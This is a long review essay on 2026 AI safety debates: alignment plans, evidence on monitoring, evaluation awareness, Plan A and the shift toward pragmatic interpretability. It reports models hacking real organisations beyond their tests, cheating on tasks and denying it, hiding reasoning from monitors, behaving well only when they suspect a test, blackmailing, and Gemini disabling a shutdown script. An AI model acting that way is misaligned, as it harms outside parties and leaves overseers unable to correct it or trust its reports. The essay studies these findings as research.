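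The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He also concedes that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating what they write. 华侨网's Chinese translation, *很不幸，我们造出了“异星心智”* (2026), includes an editor's comment that Pachocki was stating a personal position and that OpenAI had not announced a halt to scaling. Nobody has settled who would define the shared standards.

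The companies differ in how much they want to leave to AI. Shah and colleagues, citing a 2022 statement, describe OpenAI's approach as focused on automating alignment research. They prefer to treat automation as a way to speed up the research, not as the main aim. Both approaches still require that people can trust the AI that does the work.

### Evidence that current methods help

Some safeguards have improved a lot. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described testers' attempts to find a general way around a model's safety rules. This took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system remained vulnerable, and the result is about people misusing AI, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI has dangerous goals of its own.

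The evidence on misalignment comes mainly from Anthropic's models. In November 2026 the company rated Claude Mythos 5.2's misalignment risk as low. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had both found the earlier Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

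Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low. He has reviewed many of these assessments and thinks they usually lead to good decisions, though he calls them "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and the company then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He strongly disagrees with its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, since METR had just published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

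Anthropic has also looked for serious failures it might have missed. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the setup had connected them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as severe.

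The scan's size is reassuring, but an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which the model had internet access, including the transcript that contained the fourth incident. The larger scan was also designed to find a particular kind of failure. It would have missed, for example, a model that deliberately did poor safety research without going online.

### Evidence that oversight is getting harder

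In tests that AISI ran in July, Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The result is therefore better evidence of the model's own tendencies than of the risk to an ordinary customer.

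Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models. Cheating also seems widespread. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it.

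Models that misbehave are less dangerous if people can catch them. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to forecast how catching them might become harder. By December, AISI had found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, some of them faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

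One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning on hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now solve some hard mathematics problems with no written working. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while those the best earlier model could solve this way would take the student about 6. Readable reasoning is one of the indispensable measures in Hobbhahn's plan, but this result suggests that a model could do a lot of thinking that no monitor would read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

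Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who worked on Google DeepMind's plan, are worried about the same trend. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, they argue that developers must try to keep models' reasoning readable. According to 凤凰网, they see a worrying decline in how readable Astra's reasoning is and think competition may weaken companies' incentive to fix it. They still believe companies can close this gap in the plan and build more capable models safely if they design them to reason openly.

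### Whether models behave well because they suspect a test

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes good test results harder to interpret. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines Anthropic's figures. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored awareness of a test as having shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

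These figures don't show which way the choices changed. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in AISI's exercise. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness matters but gives little or no estimate of its effect on behaviour.

Models newer than Mythos 5 behave better, which may be because better training made them safer or because they are better at recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

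### How hard alignment is

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most pessimistic argument of 2025 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that any superintelligence built using "anything remotely like current techniques" will kill everyone. They argue that developers train a model rather than write its goals into it, so they can't tell what it will pursue once it has options that it never had in training. Nor can developers learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

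Shah and colleagues make the best case against this, arguing from continuity. They assume that AI's general abilities don't make large jumps when computing power and research effort increase gradually. If so, developers can test their methods on each generation of AI and find mistaken assumptions before the mistakes become catastrophic. A plan then has to work only for the next few steps, not for an arbitrarily capable AI, and by the end of those steps researchers will have better evidence and better AI to help them.

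The two sides disagree mainly about how much people can learn from AI that can't yet take over. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. His proposal begins with getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, where it has no such option. Developers then need good reason to expect it to follow instructions on dangerous inputs too, because they can't test this by giving it a real chance to take over.

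Pessimists think good results on safe inputs might be uninformative, however many there are, because a misaligned AI could also behave well when it has no opportunity to do harm. Optimists can answer that researchers learn more than whether an AI passed, since they can also vary the training and create misaligned models on purpose to check whether their methods detect them. Anthropic cites experience of this kind in its risk report, but on that evidence alone it calls hidden severe misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

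The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The AISI exercise and the four incidents that Anthropic found are what we would expect under continuity, because models failed in serious but survivable ways and people could study the failures. Newer models then behaved better in tests. But reasoning without written work jumped from 6 minutes to 40 within a single generation. Shah and colleagues assume continuity in general abilities, but their plan also requires that the properties that make AI easy to oversee change slowly enough for people to adapt.

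Continuity also doesn't guarantee much time. Shah and colleagues explicitly don't assume any limit on how fast AI improves from one year to the next. If AI research doubled in speed, a step that used to take six months would take three, and people would have half as long to find and fix each problem. Under the plan, AI would then do more of the safety work, which brings back the difficulty of trusting what it produces.

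Some of the dispute arises because people have different AI systems in mind. Anthropic's low rating applies to one model, Google DeepMind's plan covers AI at about the level of the most skilled people, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about superintelligence. A researcher could accept all three and carry out the existing plan for the next few generations of AI, while doubting that it would be safe to go further without something new. She would have until AI reached the dangerous level to do foundational research, so her time would depend on both when AGI arrived and how long takeoff lasted.

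### A plan that relies on policy

The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes roughly this position. It relies on current methods to contain AI as capable as the most brilliant humans, but not to align superintelligence. To gain time for better methods, it relies on an agreement between the US and China.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander argues that China might accept a pause because its leaders share some American worries about losing control of AI and, being behind, would benefit from an agreement that kept the two countries level. During the pause, developers would keep AI in guarded data centres that it could not copy itself out of. AI from other companies and countries would monitor it and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander thinks current alignment techniques might more or less work at this level, but the plan is designed to be safe even if they don't.

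These AI researchers would first look for ways to make AI trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. Alexander imagines that people would then invest tens of billions of researcher-years in the problem, tens of millions of times as much as Soares assumed in his model. That would easily be enough to finish any work that researchers can do in parallel. It would be enough to finish Soares's 25-year pieces in ten years only if AI can think through the steps faster than people can.

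The plan has its own deadline. Alexander gives three reasons why a pause could not last indefinitely:

- Agreements decay. The last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years.
- Either country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, with which it could develop a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade.
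- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI.

Around 2040, if people had become very certain that AI was aligned, they would give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear launches and coups, while governments kept making policy. Alexander thinks the risks of waiting would then be much smaller. If AI advised that making superintelligence safe would take until 2100, he would wait that long.

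The December results from AISI also matter for Plan A, which relies on monitoring for most of a decade. Alexander expects reasoning to stay readable once companies no longer have to race, and Shah and Dragan's worry about competition gives this some support. But if models reason silently simply because they have become more capable, an agreement would not reverse the trend by itself. Developers would have to choose designs that keep reasoning visible, which would probably mean lower performance, and the agreement would have to make everyone accept that.

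### What would show that a plan is adequate

Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use to show that an AI is not dangerously misaligned. Each depends on different evidence and would fail in a different way.

| Argument | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI could not cause severe harm even if it tried | It fails at dangerous tasks although testers try hard to help it succeed | It succeeds at one of them |
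| People would notice harmful actions and stop them | Monitors catch nearly all attempts by a model that testers have trained to cause harm | Such a model often succeeds, or the monitors fail to report it |
| Training gave the AI the intended goals | It behaves as intended in important situations unlike those in training | It pursues something else in those situations |
| People understand the AI well enough to certify it | They can show from its internals that it will produce only safe outputs | It does something that their analysis had ruled out |

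Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that the first argument might soon stop applying, and they thought the last was far off. That leaves developers depending mostly on monitoring and training. AISI's findings weaken the argument from monitoring, and the incidents of 2026 weaken the one from training. Neither result refutes Google DeepMind's plan, which combines the defences because Shah and colleagues expected each to have holes. The combination fails only if both defences fail in the same situation, so the most useful tests would be for models that are both misaligned and hard to monitor.

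To be 95% confident that a model takes a catastrophic action in fewer than one in a million high-stakes decisions, testers would need about three million independent trials without any such action. Even then, the trials would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently in situations that looked like tests.

A more direct experiment would change only whether the model believes it is being tested. If Mythos 5.2 behaved just as well when convinced the situation was real, that would be good evidence that training had made it safer. If it behaved much worse, the low rating would lose much of its support. Until someone runs such experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

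Outsiders would also need to see the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. She thinks independent investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

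Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after the incidents to improve safety. But neither has said publicly what finding would convince it that its whole approach was inadequate. A researcher deciding whether to rely on a plan can still set such a condition for herself. For example, she could decide in advance how often a monitor must miss sabotage before she stops improving monitors and works on something else.

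## How research groups changed course as forecasts shortened

Some research groups have publicly explained why they gave up on an approach. MIRI did so several times as its forecasts shortened, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team did so in December 2025. Interpretability is the study of how the calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. The team, led by Neel Nanda, had been trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, but it dropped that goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now looks for problems that stand in the way of AGI going well and tests solutions on existing models. The team urged other researchers to do the same.

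The team gave several reasons for replacing a long scientific project with work that is useful sooner. Timelines were not the main one, although shorter timelines would seem to favor the same change.

### The work that taught the team too little

People who wanted to reverse-engineer a network hoped to describe what it had learned completely enough to rule out deception. The main obstacle was superposition, where concepts overlap inside a network so that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Studying neurons one at a time therefore reveals little.

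Researchers tried to get round this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity inside a model, a long list of numbers *x*, as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity that researchers hope corresponds to a single concept, and each *f* measures how strongly that concept is present. There can be far more patterns than neurons, but training pushes nearly all the *f*s to zero for any one input, so a person has only a few to interpret. Early results were exciting. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a pattern representing God that researchers found in a 512-neuron network, and reports that tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

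Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how closely they reconstructed a model's activations and how few patterns they needed to do so, and found designs that improved on both measures. But perfect reconstruction seemed unrealistic, and the team did not know how small the error had to be or how a slightly smaller error would be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) doubts that he learned much in the first half of 2024.

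The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from a few interpretable patterns would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly wrong. The autoencoders also did poorly on tasks such as making a model forget chosen information. They were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal of whether the model has any information about the person it has been asked about. Simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The team decided that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

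### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

A five-person team led by Jack Lindsey tried to suppress this awareness. It used a pair of prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other telling the model that it was talking to a real user. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for each prompt and took the difference:

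*v* = activity for the test prompt − activity for the real-user prompt.

They then subtracted *v* from the model's activity while it took the alignment tests. Measured misalignment rose to about 8%.

This is close to the experiment that would help people interpret Claude Mythos 5.2's good test results. But subtracting *v* may have changed more than whether the model thought it was being tested. If *v* also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused bad behaviour that the model would not otherwise have shown. Nanda's team considered this and thought it unlikely. The method also only partly reduced the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% could be too low.

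Nanda's team drew practical lessons from the audit. Nobody could have done this work much earlier, because before 2025 models rarely behaved differently when they noticed they were being tested. A rough understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet was enough for Lindsey's team. Sparse autoencoders did no better than a single pair of prompts, although in 2024 Nanda's team would have expected them to help with exactly this kind of task.

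Sometimes researchers could explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was going to shut it down, Nanda's team first read the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and let itself be shut down. Once the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

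### How far timelines were a reason

The team gives two reasons for changing course. The first is progress in AI. Newer models sometimes deceive people, cheat on tasks or notice that they are being tested, so researchers can study these problems directly. They can also train a model to have a hidden goal and check whether their methods find it. The second is that interpretability research had produced useful partial understanding, but complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. For example, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did.

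Neither reason is about when AGI will arrive. The team discusses timelines separately, among the beliefs its approach depends on. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, but says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because research with feedback progresses faster for the same effort. It also considers AGI in two to five years likely enough that it particularly values work that pays off in that time. It accepts that people who are confident in very long timelines won't share some of its urgency.

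A member of the team who came to expect AGI in 2045 would therefore still have most of the reasons for the change. The team also tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and drops it if not. No serious forecast is short enough to require this limit, which is meant to stop researchers from wasting months on an unpromising idea.

The timing also fits poorly with a change driven by forecasts. The team changed course during 2025, when several well-known forecasters of short timelines were moving their dates later. Jurkovic's median, for instance, shifted later by two years between December 2024 and February 2026. Nanda had also made part of the case for the change before the announcement, arguing in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability could not give very confident conclusions but was still worth having as one safeguard among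 several.

### The rest of Google DeepMind's safety group

Timelines more clearly influenced the larger group that includes Nanda's team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) says the group is now "fully in the midgame" and focuses more on getting safety measures into Google's systems. The group used to prefer conceptual approaches that might work even for superintelligence, and it avoided the day-to-day alignment of Google's Gemini models, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Now a team called Deep Alignment works closely with Gemini's developers.

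Shah and Farquhar give three reasons. First, current models are probably similar enough to the first systems that greatly speed up AI research that progress on current models would carry over to those systems. Second, choices that developers make now may affect later models. Third, the group wants to be prepared in case timelines are short and a near-future Gemini model drives AI research. Only the third reason is directly about timelines, though the first is more plausible if those systems arrive soon.

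Shah has said that the group often looks between three months and five years ahead, according to a transcript excerpt in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*. He also has a reason for practical work that has little to do with timelines. In an interview with Wiblin recorded the same week Nanda's team published its post, Shah argued that working out what safety work to do is easier than doing it inside a company with many competing demands.

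The group still does theory. In work close to agent foundations, it has proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. It has also worked on how an AI debater can expose an opponent who hides a mistake by breaking an easy question into many hard ones.

### Whether a ten-year limit rules out breakthroughs

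Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected to the reasoning in Google DeepMind's post. He thought that asking how research will have an impact, and wanting that impact within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within a decade, and trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. He worried that a generation of safety researchers was giving up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence without knowing what they were losing.

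Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should generally favour it. Shah added that methods such as monitoring could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Ngo later thanked Shah for the pushback. Someone else, probably Nanda, replied that although nothing would "solve" alignment, incremental work could still greatly reduce the risk. In their view, a complete change of approach might reduce it further or might waste a lot of time.

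Ngo then narrowed his claim. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and does not think humanity's survival depends on researchers first understanding intelligence deeply. But he thinks work is reliably beneficial only if it aims at something principled, and that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are almost the only parts of AI safety that do. He thinks other work could help only with luck and could easily do harm.

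Shah found this an odd combination of views. He argued that if the outcome is uncertain, humanity is probably on the steep part of an S-shaped curve, where many modest improvements each raise the chance of success. He allowed for exceptions, such as a 70% chance that things will go well almost regardless of what people do and a 30% chance that they will go badly almost regardless. Incremental work would then achieve little, but Shah thought few people believed anything like that.

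Ngo and Shah disagree here about whether many small improvements add up, and hardly at all about timelines, so a new forecast would probably not bring their views closer.

The history of science gives Ngo's argument less support than it seems to. People remember Newton and Darwin because their questions turned out to matter, and have forgotten most of the curious people whose questions did not. Another commenter, apparently Wei Dai, pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field set that goal aside when it began scaling up deep learning to improve its scores.

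But the team's own best example partly supports Ngo. According to its post, Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. The model then blackmailed people more often. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. Another of his projects ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced any findings, which is well beyond two weeks. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey can work this way because his group has excellent judgement and early access to new models that hardly anyone else has studied.

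The team also concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They think some researchers should pursue it, but that too many already prefer it. This claim is about what the next researcher should work on, so Ngo could accept it and still want some people to do undirected research anyway.

A firm ten-year limit would be harder to defend on timelines alone. Under Ord's payoff rule, a project that takes slightly longer than ten years keeps more than half its value on his own forecast and about a quarter on Kokotajlo's March 2026 figures, so a promising enough project would be worth starting on either forecast. The better reason for the limit is the team's claim that long projects without milestones tend to go wrong unnoticed.

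### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the team's post, defends full reverse-engineering. Its author works on OpenAI's interpretability team but was writing in a personal capacity. The author compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each test gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The author also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If researchers understand why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on a new kind of AI, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

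The author also argues that ambitious work does provide feedback. Researchers can test whether they have found the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour persists. In 2022 researchers did this for the simple task of working out which of two people a sentence should mention next. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in all, and still left out a large part of the network. By late 2025 the OpenAI researchers could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and often needed only a day to understand the result fully.

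The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the OpenAI researchers trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier work explained an existing one. Parts chosen at random from the new models are also much harder to understand than those in the published explanations. The author hopes this research could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

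One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a capable AI, even in principle, because it contains far more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. To answer a single question with certainty, someone would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changed the answer.

Another commenter thought practical methods would stop being useful beyond a certain point. If developers use a signal of bad behaviour to train a model, the model may learn to hide the signal. Ambitious methods might avoid this, and there could be time to develop them because AGI may be more than a few years away and AI might do much of the work. This commenter would call a research direction promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. If the November 2026 dates from Lifland and colleagues are right, the case for ambitious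 methods depends almost entirely on AI doing the work.

Interpretability has already helped people build better AI. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 worked out which parts of an image affected a network's answer and used this to find a better image classifier. They did this without a complete account of the network, so the example also fits Nanda's approach.

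Later results have not settled the question. Nanda's team has helped put probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, into Google's defences against misuse. It also investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model meant harm. But *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post, presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted, and frontier models have many billions.

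Nanda's team recommends trying the simplest methods first, and one of the best is reading a model's written reasoning, but AISI has since found that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Shah and Farquhar consider it a key goal of their interpretability work to prepare for models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. If such models arrive, the ability to read a model's internals will matter more, and research that looked too slow in 2025 may have been worth continuing.

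### How many people work on what

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has the most detailed figures for the whole field. It sorts published work into research agendas and estimates how many full-time researchers work on each. It covers the year to 30 November 2025, just before Nanda's team announced its change.

| Agenda | What the researchers do | Full-time researchers |
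|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training on their outputs | more than 500 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors that block attacks and misuse | 100 or more |
| Reverse engineering | Work out a network's internal algorithms | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Develop sparse autoencoders and similar tools | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple internal tools to specific safety problems | 30–60 |
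| Monitoring written reasoning | Look for signs of misbehaviour in what models write | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from models that may be misaligned | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop the theory that Wentworth works on | 1–10 |

The figure for pragmatic interpretability comes from a separate entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). On these estimates, about two to seven times as many people were trying to reverse-engineer networks as were doing the kind of work Nanda's team now recommends. This supports the team's impression that few interpretability researchers were taking its approach, but the ranges are wide and some people appear under both headings.

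Iterative alignment is by far the largest agenda in the table, but we can infer little about safety researchers' timelines from its size. The teams that train models into usable products do most of this work, and companies would employ them whether AGI was two years away or fifty. Few people work on natural abstractions, which could be because of short timelines, but could equally be because of a lack of suitable mathematicians, employers or money, or doubts about the theory.

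The estimates are rough because Arb Research's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, they used public information and mostly captured work that is already easy to write a paper about. This probably makes early theoretical research look smaller than it is. They also used language models to help process the material, and a commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found that one entry listed papers under titles that seemed invented.

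The size of the field depends on who is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022. At 20% annual growth, roughly the rate that Arb Research's reviewers suggest, there would have been about 520 by 2025. But iterative alignment alone has about that many, so the two estimates evidently differ on whether to include people who make commercial models better behaved. A reader of the growth analysis also thought it had missed dozens of organisations.

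Safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies that Arb Research compares, and less than 1% at one of them, even though some of their leaders expect AI research to be fully automated within a few years. The leaders who gave a date said mid-2027, March 2028, or between 2028 and 2035.

Funding for theory is harder to measure because the review does not add up public funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $1 million for research on why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave generally. That subject hardly existed before 2025. The former MIRI researchers were much less successful when they requested money to continue agent foundations research.

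Resolution, a well-funded group that plans to automate alignment research, may be a newer source of money for theory. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that it could plausibly become the "rallying point" for principled alignment work. He would regret this if Resolution mainly hired people to carry out research directions that others had defined, because he wants a place where researchers can explore more freely. So even generous funding for principled research may not pay for slow, open-ended work. Ngo also fears that Resolution's attempt to automate research will make AI more capable.

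### What caused what

Shorter timelines may not explain all these changes, because faster AI progress can lead a group to change both its forecasts and its research in the same year without either change causing the other. For example, when models began to recognise tests, this was a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it also gave interpretability researchers something important to study. Nanda's team could have been responding only to the new research topic.

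A research agenda can also affect how much weight people give to early dates for AGI. Nanda's team says short timelines deserve extra attention partly because they are the easiest case to work on, since today's models will be a better guide to the dangerous ones if AGI comes soon. That is a good reason for people skilled at experiments to prepare for an early arrival, even if they think a late one is more likely. But someone who reads only their research plans could easily conclude that they expect AGI soon.

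Researchers may also come to believe forecasts that justify what they already do. A theorist has an interest in believing there is time for theory, and an engineer at an AI company has an interest in believing there isn't. Working with the newest models daily might also shorten an engineer's timelines, either because she has better evidence or because she hears mostly from colleagues who agree with her. But a researcher's agenda does not fully determine their forecast. In MIRI's 2023 poll, one researcher's answer was decades later than the median.

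Researchers with different timelines can also choose different employers without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 of 100 new researchers have short timelines and 50 have long ones. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second join AI companies, 80% of the companies' recruits will have short timelines, compared with 20% of everyone else. A survey taken afterwards would find a strong link between timelines and type of work, but it could not show whether people had chosen their jobs because of their timelines or changed their timelines after taking the jobs.

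Urgency probably affects careers most at this stage. Jurkovic's advice not to spend a year gaining credentials would apply even more strongly to a doctorate. If many people follow such advice, universities will train fewer theorists, and those who do enrol will tend to have longer timelines. But Jurkovic's advice is not evidence that anyone followed it. Ord's recollection that he believed he had no time for another book is clearer evidence of an effect, but it comes from only one person.

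The forecasts published in November 2026 could provide a better test because they changed so quickly. Someone could compare what research groups planned in the summer with what they are doing a year later, and ask which groups accepted the new dates. If those groups moved towards practical work and the others did not, timelines would be a likely cause. However, METR's estimate was also news about how much research AI can now do, which might lead a theorist to change how she works even if she still expected AGI in 2040.
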